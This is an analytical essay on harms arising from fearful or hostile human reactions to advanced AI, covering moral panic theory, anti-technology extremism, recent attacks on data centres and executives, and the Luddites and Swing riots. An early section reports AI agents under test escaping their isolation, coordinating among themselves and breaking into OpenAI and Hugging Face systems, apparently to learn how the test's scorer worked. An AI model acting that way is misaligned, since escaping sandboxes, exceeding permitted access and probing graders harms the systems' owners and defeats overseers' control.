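# Risks from fearful or hostile human reactions to advanced AI

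## How reactions to AI can become a danger of their own

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can harm people directly, for example by breaking into computers or helping someone plan an attack. People's reactions to AI can also do harm. A frightened person may sabotage a power line. A government may rush through a bad law, or rush its own military programme because it fears a rival's. Harm that comes from how people respond to a danger, rather than from the danger itself, is a *second-order risk*. Reactions can also prevent harm, and most opposition to AI is ordinary politics, such as petitions, lawsuits, planning objections and votes.

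Risk researchers studied this problem long before chatbots became a concern. Kasperson (2012) described how events that technical experts rate as minor, such as low-level radiation exposure, can provoke strong public concern and large economic losses. The effects may spread to technologies and institutions unrelated to the original event. Kasperson expected the largest ripple effects from events that people dread, understand poorly, or both. The same process can also lead a society to dismiss a danger that deserves attention.

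AI fits that description because people dread it and understand it poorly, but it is not a minor hazard that the public has exaggerated.

### Why fear of AI has real grounds

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps on their own, inside isolated virtual computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around the isolation, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*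 (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The figures are approximate because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools, which they say are often unreliable. The break-in itself is not in doubt, since both companies disclosed it. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

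The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens of other incidents that METR had documented across the major AI companies. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, but they brought forward the replacement of their own systems by years. None of this proves the worst forecasts, such as human extinction. But people who become afraid after reading these documents are reacting to real events, so public ignorance is the wrong starting point for explaining hostility to AI.

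### From a perceived threat to a reaction, and back

Harm from reactions to AI usually builds in stages. Somebody perceives a threat, decides who is to blame, and acts. Companies, police and governments respond, and their response changes how threatening the world looks to everyone else.

Fear of AI and hostility toward it initially depend more on what people believe AI is doing than on what it is actually doing. The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) argues that beliefs about AI's effect on employment could drive violence even if actual job losses turn out smaller than people think. Others worry about electricity bills, surveillance, the loss of human skills, or the end of humanity, and the same person may have several of these worries at once.

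AI differs from older machines most in how hard it is to know whom to blame. A weaver in 1811 could see the mill owner who had installed the new frame. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence, argues in *Beyond Misuse* (2026) that AI creates an *accountability gap*, in which an automated decision harms someone but no identifiable person made it. For example, an algorithm might refuse a benefits claim because of design choices that engineers made months earlier, without knowing that the claimant existed. Veilleux-Lepage thinks the anger then shifts to a visible target, such as a chief executive, a researcher, a local councillor who voted for a data centre, or the building itself.

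Backlash, meaning public opposition to AI in all its forms, is mostly lawful. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* notes that most opposition to data centres stays within the law and rests on practical complaints about electricity prices, water, noise and land. Grievance is necessary for anti-AI violence but far from sufficient. Veilleux-Lepage points out that hundreds of millions of people have the grievances, yet fewer than a handful of alleged attackers had acted on them by the spring of 2026. (The count would be higher if it included the European anarchist cells that name AI among several targets.) Another ingredient is the belief that lawful channels are closed. Veilleux-Lepage describes a "tempo problem", in which AI changes working and private life faster than courts, legislatures and labour protections can adapt, so people with a real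 complaint find nobody able to deal with it. The Soufan Center (2026) found a similar complaint in online commentary, much of which accuses local elected officials of not caring.

At the far end, a few people hold a fixed doctrine. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, describes a flexible set of ideas whose ultimate goal is to eradicate technology. For second-order risk, *anti-technology extremism* means holding that goal and believing that violence or sabotage is justified to reach it. The second condition matters because some movements want to dismantle the technological system by legal and peaceful means, as Lubrano (2026) points out in *War Against Technology*. Specialists disagree about how far AI has changed the doctrine. Tech Policy Press' *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* treats hostility to technology as a worldview that AI is now making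 independent of older ideologies. Lubrano's cases look more mixed. They involve anarchist cells, eco-fascists, and individuals with no known ties, including the man prosecutors accuse of throwing a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026.

Government responses to anti-AI extremism may also increase the danger. *Securitization* means treating a political or social question as a security threat, and so justifying exceptional measures. Lubrano and Veilleux-Lepage both expect it to backfire if governments apply it to opponents of AI in general, because peaceful critics who come under suspicion will conclude that lawful channels really are closed. The Counter Extremism Project adds that casting suspicion so widely makes it harder to spot the few people who are preparing violence. Lubrano also warns that doing nothing lets extremist ideas spread. These predictions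 rest on reasoning, and neither Lubrano nor Veilleux-Lepage tests them against data.

### Four routes to harm

*Violence and sabotage* are the most obvious way that reactions to AI can become dangerous. They injure or frighten the people attacked, and an attack on a shared system such as the power grid also hurts people who have no connection with AI.

*Bad policy made in alarm* does less visible damage. Legislators under pressure may forbid the wrong thing, or push a dangerous activity to a place where nobody monitors it. In the cryptography announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who holds that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, a parliament that reacted to the news by banning such tests would leave the flaws in place and deprive defenders of their head start. The companies have an interest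 in this conclusion, and the argument supports searching for existing flaws much more strongly than it supports building ever more capable models. Well-founded alarm can produce bad law, but sometimes the alarm behind a policy is a *moral panic*, which exaggerates a supposed threat to society beyond the evidence and fixes on a group to blame.

*Scapegoating* means blaming a person or group for harm that it did not cause, or caused only in small part. The accountability gap makes it more likely. An executive who decided to release a system is responsible for the result, a councillor who approved a building bears much less responsibility, and an ethnic or religious group bears none. Yet Veilleux-Lepage warns that anger at AI companies can become part of antisemitic conspiracy narratives. Misplaced blame harms the people it falls on and leaves the actual cause unaddressed.

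*Racing between states* can happen without an angry public. In a *security dilemma*, the steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe, and the rival responds in kind. If the United States speeds up military AI because it fears China, and China speeds up because it fears the United States, both may cut the testing that would have kept the systems under control. Fear of a rival is a reason to speed up and fear of the technology is a reason to slow down, and people can feel both. The Soufan Center cites a Gallup finding that about 79 percent of Americans think it important for their country to have more advanced AI than others, although most view AI's effects negatively.

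### Justified, lawful, harmful

Public debate about reactions to AI often mixes up three questions that need separate answers: whether the fear is justified, whether the reaction is lawful, and whether the reaction reduces or increases total harm.

An attack on power cables in Berlin at the start of 2026 left 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses without electricity. According to Lubrano, the Vulkangruppe, an anarchist network, claimed responsibility and presented the attack as resistance to the fossil fuel industry and to AI's power-hungry data centres. Concern about data centres' electricity use has some basis. The Counter Extremism Project quotes US Department of Energy figures that put data centres at about 4.4 percent of American electricity use in 2023 and at between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028, though the German share may differ. But the attack was a crime, and it harmed households and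 firms that do not decide where data centres go.

The aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in went differently. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that by 24 July leading figures in the industry were pressing OpenAI to explain what had happened, and that the company promised a public technical report without giving a date. METR's investigators first arrived on 29 July. MLex's *OpenAI to slow launch of new AI models after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the company announced in mid-August that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" its most advanced models. OpenAI and METR both published their reports on 26 August, and OpenAI's listed new safeguards: more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access, and much more computing power for monitoring how models reason. It is uncertain how much of this the outside pressure caused.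 OpenAI had its own reasons to fix the problem, and it attributed the safeguards partly to the abilities of a forthcoming model. The pressure also came more from executives and journalists than from the general public. The link is closest for disclosure, since the demand and the promise came within days of each other.

An arms race can be lawful on both sides and still raise the danger for everyone, while a sit-in at a building site may break the law and hurt nobody. Some people overlook such differences and conclude that a justified fear justifies an attack. Others conclude from an attack that the fear behind it was foolish, although arson is no evidence either way about whether AI is dangerous. Total harm is the hardest of the three to judge, because it requires a guess at what would have happened without the reaction.

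### Why the kinds of evidence need separate treatment

Scholars, pollsters, police and companies have all produced evidence on these reactions, and each kind has a characteristic weakness.

Theorists can explain how one stage might lead to the next, but Veilleux-Lepage acknowledges that *Beyond Misuse* tests no hypothesis on a representative dataset, does not predict how often violence will occur, and draws mainly on North America, the United Kingdom and Western Europe. Historians know how earlier conflicts over machines ended, but they choose which ones to compare with the present. Recent attacks are the most direct evidence of violence, but there are few of them. Lubrano notes that nobody has compiled a comprehensive database of them and that existing databases often classify such attacks as "left-wing" or "anarchist", so better labelling may explain part of any apparent rise.

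Polls can measure how many people are afraid, or how many say that violence is acceptable. Saying so is easy, and hardly anyone who says it will act. Unlike polls, experiments can establish that a message changed attitudes, by randomly assigning people to see different messages. Researchers have used them to study the *fear appeal*, a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat, and the *radical flank effect*, the change in support for a movement's moderates that its more extreme members cause. But no ethical experiment can measure whether a message makes somebody commit arson.

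That limit matters for the dispute over *safety advocates*, the researchers, writers and campaigners who warn that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and who ask for limits on it. Their public statements are a good record of what they said but poor evidence of what any listener did because of it. With a formal model, a game theorist can prove what two rival states would do given certain aims and information, but the proof is relevant to the United States and China only to the extent that those assumptions fit them. Official documents are the best source for what police, prosecutors and companies did and the reasons they gave. But an indictment is an allegation until a court rules on it, and a company that reports on its own accident is an interested party. Even METR worked under terms that let OpenAI remove non-public information from its text.

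Keeping the kinds separate also helps avoid counting one argument several times. Lubrano, the Counter Extremism Project, The Soufan Center and Tech Policy Press all take the accountability gap from Veilleux-Lepage, so the five publications contain a single theoretical argument, which has not yet been tested.

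## Theories of how fear of a technology turns into panic or violence

The accountability gap is part of the newest of several theories about how fear of a technology leads to panic or violence. Sociologists have asked since the 1970s why whole societies overreact to a threat, while scholars of terrorism ask why a few people attack. A theory can explain one of these well without explaining the other.

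### Moral panic and the technology cycle

The sociologist Stanley Cohen developed the idea of moral panic in his 1972 book *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, about Britain's reaction to seaside scuffles between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. Critcher (2008) lays out Cohen's sequence in *Moral Panic Analysis*. Something comes to look like a threat to society's values, and the mass media present it as a stereotype. Editors, bishops and politicians condemn it, experts diagnose it, and the authorities try to remedy it. Then the problem fades from view or gets worse. Cohen thought a panic could stop or change course partway through this sequence.

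Cohen's "folk devils" are the people whom the coverage turns into symbols of the threat. Reporters exaggerate what they did, predict worse to come, and use their name as shorthand for danger. Police and courts, now on the alert, see more of the behaviour they are looking for. Cohen also expected the label to change how these people behaved, so that youths described as warring gangs would start to act like them and the reaction would become a cause of the problem. Critcher notes that this effect proved difficult to demonstrate, and Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, adds that a panic can also halt the behaviour or turn it into something different.

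Cohen's theory explains why people become alarmed, but not why the alarm comes back with each new device. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, by the psychologist Amy Orben (2020), tries to explain this with a cycle of four stages. First, people assume that a new technology affects everyone in the same way and that society cannot steer it, and they blame it for a trend that already worries them. Politicians then win credit by taking up the worry and hand the search for answers to scientists. The scientists have no theory left over from the previous technology, so they start again from basic questions. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and people worry about that instead. Hardly anyone now worries about crime dramas or comic books, but in 1941 the American pediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime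 dramas on radio and film. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for children's maladjustment, and restrictive legislation followed.

If the cycle applies to AI, alarm will subside when the next technology appears, whatever researchers have found by then. Alarm that kept growing after people had become used to AI would be evidence against it. Orben's cases are also an uncertain guide to AI because they are mostly worries about how children spend their leisure, while concerns about AI include systems breaking into companies' computers. And the fact that past technologies turned out to be tolerable cannot show that the next one will be. Orben herself thinks that seriously harmful technologies will eventually appear, and she wants faster research so that governments can catch them. She also cites a warning from David Collingridge, a theorist of technology policy, that by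 the time a technology's harm is plain, it is so embedded that controlling it is slow and expensive. She mostly criticizes how politicians and scientists respond to alarm, and is much less critical of people for being alarmed.

### Testing AI alarm against the five criteria

In 1994 the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed five criteria for identifying a moral panic, which Critcher quotes: concern, hostility, consensus, disproportionality and volatility.

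*Concern* means heightened worry, visible in polls, media coverage and lobbying. Alarm about AI easily meets this criterion. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, list temporary halts to data-centre construction from San Francisco to Thailand, protests in India, Britain and France, and American students who booed mentions of AI at their graduations.

*Hostility* requires a target, and anger about AI fits this criterion poorly. Classic folk devils were young, poor or foreign, whereas people angry about AI mostly aim at rich companies and their executives, or at the software itself. Goode's *moral panics and disproportionality* defends the concept against critics who compare a panic to people trapped in a burning building, replying that a natural disaster does not typically involve a folk devil, whereas the alarm over LSD in the 1960s did. By that standard,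 fear of an AI system that escapes control is nearer to fear of a disaster. The criterion fits a smaller episode much better. Luccioni and LaCroix describe amateur detectives who accuse authors of passing off AI text as their own. Suspected writers have lost book deals and jobs, and the damage has fallen disproportionately on Black and other nonwhite authors. Early detection software was biased against non-native speakers of English. Some of the accused may well have used AI, but this scapegoating still fits Cohen's account.

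*Consensus* requires some minimum agreement, across society or a sizeable part of it, that the threat is real, serious and the fault of the group in question. Americans of both parties oppose new data centres, but Luccioni and LaCroix observe that protesters' placards show anything from killer robots to surveillance cameras to figures for chatbots' water use. The protesters are all alarmed, but they have no shared view of what is wrong. Garland thinks unified reactions have become rarer in general, because the targets of a panic now have experts and activists who speak up for them, and a panic may turn into a culture war between more evenly matched sides. AI companies can defend themselves far better than a teenage gang could.

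*Disproportionality* matters most, since Goode and Ben-Yehuda wrote that the whole concept of moral panic rests on it. Public concern must exceed what the objective harm would justify, so identifying a panic requires knowing how large the harm is. This is feasible for some fears about AI. An engineer can measure how much water a data centre uses, although Luccioni and LaCroix complain that information is so scarce that the same inaccurate numbers keep circulating. Nobody can measure the harm from a future loss of control in this way. Present alarm is excessive if the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, but mild if it is one in ten. A critic who calls this fear a moral panic has therefore already assumed the disputed claim that the risk is small.

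Expecting exaggeration can also mislead researchers. Garland describes how Philip Jenkins, who wrote several books on moral panics, set out to debunk fears about child abuse images on the internet. Jenkins came away convinced that the problem was real and neglected.

*Volatility* means that a panic erupts suddenly and soon subsides. Britain's first panic about mugging, in the early 1970s, lasted thirteen months. Alarm about AI has lasted longer, since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, though shorter scares have come and gone within it. Data centres were an issue in the American midterm elections of November 2026. According to Critcher, panics end when a more dramatic problem displaces them, when a law seems to settle the matter, when the symptoms decline, or when someone discredits the people who raised the alarm, but so far none of these has ended the alarm about AI.

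General alarm about AI looks more like the anxieties about environmental and biological threats that the sociologist Sheldon Ungar described in 2001. Ungar argued that these differ from old-style moral panics because they are global, often start among ordinary people, and have no definitive remedy. The sociologist Sean Hier replied that the two types have more in common than Ungar allowed. The five criteria for a moral panic fit episodes such as the hunt for AI-assisted novelists better than they fit general unease about AI.

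### Alarm that the industry cultivates

Luccioni and LaCroix, who are critics of the AI industry, call the alarm over AI a moral panic but argue that it inverts the usual pattern. In Cohen's cases, the guardians of society condemned outsiders. With AI, they say, the main people warning of catastrophe are the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the companies that build it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The target is also an imagined all-powerful machine instead of a marginalised group of people.

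Some critics argue that AI companies benefit from fear of their products. A company that warns that its product could destroy civilisation also presents it as immensely powerful, which attracts investors. Companies can use the same warning to seek subsidised energy and looser environmental rules, arguing that the country must build the technology before China does. On this view, protesters unintentionally reinforce the companies' picture of AI when they treat it as a single agent with a will of its own. This draws attention away from water use, labour conditions, surveillance and the taking of other people's work. The critics cite the Hugging Face break-in, where they say talk of rogue autonomous agents made OpenAI's security failure look like unpredictable machine behaviour.

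The inversion is less new than they suggest. Goode and Ben-Yehuda had already considered an "elite-engineered" panic, in which powerful people distract from their own failures by stirring up an issue they know is exaggerated, though they judged that elites played only a marginal role in most panics. Garland recounts a closer precedent, in which producers of Acid House records tried to provoke a moral panic about Ecstasy use at raves because the outrage was free publicity.

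If the alarm is marketing, companies should warn when warnings raise their value and stop when warnings become costly. Some of their conduct fits this pattern. Veilleux-Lepage, relying on the journalist Brian Merchant, reports that OpenAI joined a lobbying campaign for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which is hard to reconcile with its public warnings unless the company simply preferred federal rules. But the lobbying is also hard to reconcile with another motive that Luccioni and LaCroix propose, that alarm leads to expensive licensing rules which keep smaller rivals out. Many people who warn of catastrophe also have nothing to sell. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves mention some of the field's most revered researchers, and open letters with thousands of signatures. OpenAI's decision to slow its scaling after the break-in was not obviously good for business either.

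The paper is theoretical and contains no measurements. It does not show that executives' statements caused the public's fear, or that people who worry about extinction care less about water, though an experiment could test the second claim. A warning can be true even if a company profits from it. The Hugging Face break-in was a failure of corporate security and also a case of agents doing things nobody had told them to do.

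### Lubrano's three grievances

Moral panic theory explains little about arson. In *Stop the Machines*, Lubrano (2025) starts with people who destroy things and identifies three grievances that recur through two centuries of resistance to technology. The *material* grievance is that machines take away people's livelihoods, as the Luddites believed when they broke textile machinery in the early nineteenth century. The *ontological* grievance is that technology erodes people's connection to one another and to nature, a theme of the neo-Luddites of the 1980s. The *existential* grievance is that technology endangers humanity's survival. Lubrano places the most violent resistance in the existential category, because people who find the existence of modern technology intolerable see no point in regulating it.

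These extremists come mainly from three movements that dislike each other. Insurrectionary anarchists fear a "prison-society" run by a technological elite, and they have mostly attacked property. Eco-extremists believe that nature and technology are in a fight only one can survive. They have no hope of a better world and endorse indiscriminate violence. Eco-fascists think that technology cuts a race off from its land, and they have inherited the far right's readiness for mass killing.

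A small set of shared beliefs lets such different people draw on one another. They regard technology as a single "megamachine" that nobody can repair piece by piece, and themselves as defenders of something natural or human against it. They expect a collapse and think that individuals and small cells should hasten it without waiting for a leader. The American mail bomber Theodore Kaczynski inspires people in all three milieus. Lubrano predicts that this common ground could produce alliances between old enemies and more violence, but stresses that the movement is still a fringe.

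This account would be weaker if the milieus kept apart or if attackers shared none of the beliefs. There may already be a case of the second kind. In a June 2026 article for GNET, Lubrano writes that anti-technology views are not limited to the three groups. According to Veilleux-Lepage, the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home had written that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. That is an existential fear, but of only one technology, and someone who holds it may not object to railways or vaccines. A treaty limiting advanced AI could satisfy such a person but not an eco-extremist. Lubrano also studies people who have already accepted violence, so the theory explains what they believe better than how they came to believe it.

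### Veilleux-Lepage on closed channels and shifting targets

Veilleux-Lepage's *Beyond Misuse* (April 2026), which presents a framework still to be tested, puts less weight on doctrine. It examines how AI affects the conditions that produce terrorists, and Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and the Structural Drivers of Political Violence* (2026) contrasts this approach with research on how terrorists use AI.

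He sorts grievances into three domains. The *economic order* covers lost jobs, concentrated wealth and the burden data centres place on their neighbours. Status matters as well as income, because replacing a skilled worker with a machine also implies that the skill was never worth much. *State and institutional power* covers governments that fail to regulate AI, governments that use it for surveillance and war, and the prospect of a catastrophe that no institution seems able to prevent. The *social and personal fabric* covers loneliness, the loss of identity, and direct injury, such as a suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Here the person who takes revenge may be a relative of the person harmed. AI can create a grievance, intensify an old one, or become the shared target of many separate grievances.

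The accountability gap appears in all three domains. A company replaces a worker with software, though no executive decided to target that worker. A drone operator has twenty seconds to approve a strike on a target that somebody or something else selected. Veilleux-Lepage distinguishes this gap, in which blame falls on nobody, from the "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for cases in which blame falls on a human operator who had little control.

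Research on political violence, as Veilleux-Lepage says, has long treated a named, blameable target as one of the things that turn discontent into action. This suggests that there would be less violence if AI removed that target, but he predicts that people will find a substitute. This part of his argument needs the most support. People may find a substitute, and the attacks on 5G phone masts in 2020 show that a false belief about a technology can be enough to make people attack its hardware. But they might also give up, and his framework does not specify when they would do one or the other.

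The "tempo problem" is that AI spreads faster than institutions can adapt. Regulators, welfare systems, schools and professional licensing take years or decades to change, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months. In this account, speed leads to violence only indirectly, by convincing people that they cannot address their grievances lawfully. Veilleux-Lepage calls this belief the most consistent precondition for moving from grievance to violence, and he thinks it is often accurate. Residents who vote for rules on AI and then watch industry lobbyists override them, for example, have reason to hold it.

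It follows that giving opponents a channel for their grievances should reduce the danger. He cites the political scientist Dieter Rucht's comparison of anti-nuclear movements, in which governments that engaged with opponents early avoided the worst escalation, while those that dismissed or repressed them ended up with more radical opponents. The Program on Extremism's *Understanding Anti-Technology Extremism*, an account of an event at George Washington University, reports that he described regulation as a way of keeping grievances inside institutions and New York's moratorium on data centres as potentially good news. It would seriously weaken the theory if attacks proved just as common where opponents had won a moratorium, but there have been too few attacks so far to make that comparison.

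He also predicts that as executives hire guards, attackers will turn to people who are easier to reach, such as researchers on open campuses and especially local politicians, who rarely have protection and whose addresses are often public. On 6 April 2026 someone fired at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". The shooting shows that local officials are exposed, but not that attackers are turning to them because executives are better guarded. Executives were still being targeted, since Altman's home was attacked four days later, and Gibson's support for the data centre is enough to explain the attack on him. Evidence for the prediction would be attacks on officials rising as attacks on executives fell.

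Veilleux-Lepage also worries about insiders, who have already passed security. One of the two kinds he describes is the worker whom automation has displaced or devalued. As an illustration, he cites a fire in April 2026 that caused an estimated $500 million of damage at a Kimberly-Clark distribution centre in California. Prosecutors say a warehouse worker started it in anger over pay. Veilleux-Lepage concedes that the man never mentioned AI, so the case shows how much harm one aggrieved employee can do but is not evidence about grievances over AI.

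Veilleux-Lepage also considers an AI researcher who comes to believe that the work is catastrophically dangerous and turns to sabotage. No such person is known to have committed or planned violence. He asks why this researcher would not leak documents instead, as Edward Snowden did after losing faith in American surveillance. His answer is that a leak only helps if public knowledge can bring a correction in time, and this researcher thinks it is too late for that. The reasoning is coherent, but researchers have so far behaved differently. Several senior staff have left AI companies and publicly given safety as their reason, which would be pointless if they thought public opinion no longer mattered.

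### Why so few people attack

The hardest fact for grievance theories to explain is that hardly any of the people who share the complaints attack anyone, as *Beyond Misuse* itself concedes. This holds even within a single neighbourhood. Tech Policy Press notes that many of Gibson's constituents spoke out against the data centre, but only one turned to violence.

Veilleux-Lepage claims only that grievance is necessary for violence, and that other mechanisms explain which few aggrieved people become violent. He points to the psychologist Fathali Moghaddam's "staircase to terrorism", a series of narrowing steps on which most people stop early, and to Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko's distinction between radical opinions and radical action. Given that distinction, a survey that links fear of technology to support for violence measures opinions and doesn't show that fear leads people to act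 violently.

The reply is fair, but it leaves the theory with a modest claim. Veilleux-Lepage counts perceived grievances as well as real ones, and nearly every attacker has a grievance, so it is hard to imagine a case that would refute him. The claim about closed channels is easier to test, because court records and interviews could show whether attackers had tried lawful routes and given up on them or had never considered them. Lubrano adds another condition, the belief that technology is a single system beyond repair, but many people who hold some version of that belief never hurt anyone.

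The objection does not apply to moral panic theory, which does not try to explain attacks. A large number of mildly alarmed people can bring about a hasty law or a false accusation against a novelist without any of them being violent. The security dilemma does not require violent citizens either.

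## Historical attacks on machines and on the people who made them

People attacked machines and their owners two centuries before AI chatbots existed. Historians know who took part in these campaigns, how the state responded and whether the technology survived, all of which is still uncertain for AI.

### The Luddites, 1811 to 1816

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machinery in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. Workers in three regions used the name, and Randall (2006) shows in *Engines of Mischief* that their complaints differed by region.

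In Nottinghamshire, framework knitters made stockings in village workshops, mostly on rented frames. Their employers, merchants called hosiers, used wide frames to make flat cloth that less skilled workers could sew into cheap stockings. Wide frames had long made other goods without dispute, but the knitters objected to shoddy stockings and falling pay. They also believed that a charter from Charles II entitled them to destroy frames that made fraudulent goods. In March 1811 a crowd broke fifty frames in the village of Arnold. Grace's Guide, a reference site on British industrial history, puts the losses at over 200 frames in three weeks. By the end of the month the hosiers had recommended paying the old prices, and the agreement seems to have held through the summer. The attacks returned in November after it collapsed, eased in December while the two sides talked, and resumed when many hosiers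 ignored the result. Randall sees this as an old form of bargaining, in which workers combined damage with negotiation.

In Yorkshire, croppers finished woollen cloth by hand, and the shearing frame itself would abolish their trade. They had asked Parliament to keep the old laws that protected them, but it repealed those laws in 1809, which left them with nobody to negotiate with. From February 1812 they smashed the frames in small workshops or frightened the owners into dismantling them, until few small workshops still used one. The big mills were harder to attack. On 12 April soldiers and the owner, William Cartwright, fought off an assault on the mill at Rawfolds, and two attackers died of their wounds. Six days later somebody shot at Cartwright and missed. On 28 April gunmen killed another mill owner, William Horsfall.

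Veilleux-Lepage predicts that attackers will look for easier targets as executives hire guards. The croppers partly fit this pattern, because they began shooting at the owners after the owners had fortified their buildings. But Cartwright and Horsfall were responsible for the machines, so the croppers had not turned their anger on bystanders.

In Lancashire and Cheshire, rioters attacked steam-powered looms, and attacks on mills overlapped with food riots and political protest. Defenders of a mill at Middleton fatally wounded five rioters on 20 April 1812, and the firm announced soon afterwards that it would stop using its looms. On 24 April, rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 steam-powered looms.

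The government treated the attacks almost as an insurrection. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death early in 1812, although Nottingham's town clerk warned that informants would stop talking if their evidence could hang a man. The clerk was right, and Randall judges the Act useless for prosecutions, but the threat of hanging and the arrival of more troops did change the mood in Nottinghamshire. Randall cites an estimate that 35,000 soldiers and militiamen were available by the spring. Magistrates used spies, mass arrests and probably torture. Machine-breaking was largely over by the end of April 1812 because the remaining targets were too well defended, but thefts of arms and talk of revolution continued. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* records that 17 men were hanged at York in January 1813. A late raid in 1816 destroyed lace machines at Loughborough.

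Historians still disagree about whether the government's fear was reasonable. E. P. Thompson thought the movement was always on the edge of revolution, while Malcolm Thomis saw little more than a deliberate industrial tactic. Randall thinks that industrial, radical and revolutionary aims were all present, and that politics mattered more as bargaining failed. That would fit the theory that people turn to violence when peaceful channels are closed, since Nottinghamshire's knitters still hoped for help from Parliament and their movement stayed closest to a wage dispute. But someone tried to murder a hosier there too, and the regions also differed in their machines and the size of their mills, which may help explain why their movements differed.

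The knitters also sought legal protection, collecting over 10,000 signatures for a bill to regulate their trade, but the House of Lords rejected it in July 1812. The weavers won no concession on power looms, whose numbers in Britain rose from a few thousand in 1813 to about 100,000 twenty years later. Hand-loom weaving and hand cropping both died out, as the Luddites had feared. Randall considers the Luddites' reputation for blind hostility to progress a Victorian invention.

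### The Swing riots and the threshing machine

In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began a wave of riots under another invented name, Captain Swing. Their main target was the threshing machine, which separates grain from chaff. Labourers earned up to half of their winter income by threshing by hand, and a horse-driven machine let each worker thresh five times as much. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, including arson and attacks on officials. Rioters attacked 514 machines in the second half of 1830. The army put the riots down. A special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities hanged only 19 people and sent nearly 500 to Australia.

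Besides the machines, possible causes of the riots included a poor harvest, a strained system of poor relief, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tried to measure how much the machines contributed. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, added the machines listed in official farming surveys, and compared the locations with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6 percent of the parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1 percent of those with at least one. After adjustment for factors such as population density and distance from the first riot, each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 additional riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

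That correlation could mislead in two ways. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect, or some unmeasured feature of a parish may have attracted both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as an *instrumental variable*, something that influenced where the machines went but should not otherwise affect riots. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers preferred to sow wheat on light soils because heavy clay was hard to work. Parishes entirely on clay had about half as many machines as parishes with no clay, and less than half as many riots. Clay had no clear relationship with spending on the poor, the kinds of work people did, or unrest before 1830. Using only the differences in machine adoption explained by soil, Caprettini and Voth estimate that one extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more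 riots.

The estimate of 6.5 riots per machine can't be taken literally, because the roughly 600 machines in the dataset would then have produced some 3,900 riots, more than actually happened. The estimate is probably too high because most machines never appeared in print. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but machines had been advertised in only 36 of them. If each recorded machine stands for many others, the effect of a single real machine would be nearer to one riot than to six. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, but it still depends on the assumption that soil influenced riots only through machines. The comparison with earlier unrest gives limited reassurance, because riots before 1830 were so rare. Machines were also not the only cause of the riots. In the study's data, about nine in ten of the parishes that rioted had no recorded machine, though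 gaps in the records must account for some of that.

Machines led to fewer riots where displaced workers had other ways to make a living. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, the association between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. The association was also stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these two results suggestive, because the samples were too small to use the soil method. Writing for LSE, they conclude that modern societies should consider welfare and alternative employment instead of slowing technology. The evidence supports the employment recommendation fairly well. The study did not test welfare, and it had too little data to account for anger at the poor relief system of the time.

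Unlike most machine-breakers, the Swing rioters had some success. Over the next two decades, parishes near an attack bought fewer threshing and mowing machines than parishes further away, and had fewer inventors. The two groups of parishes may have differed in other ways, and machines eventually took over the harvest everywhere.

### Kaczynski, the liberation fronts and Huntingdon Life Sciences

The Luddites and the Swing rioters had the support of large communities, but Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician, worked alone from 1978 to 1996, mostly sending bombs by post. He injured 23 people and killed three: the owner of a computer shop, an advertising executive and a lobbyist for the timber industry. None of the three could have changed the industrial system he opposed. The FBI failed to identify him for 17 years. In 1995 *The Washington Post* printed his manifesto under threat of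 more bombs. His brother recognised the ideas and phrasing, and agents arrested Kaczynski the following April. He pleaded guilty, received a life sentence and died in prison in 2023.

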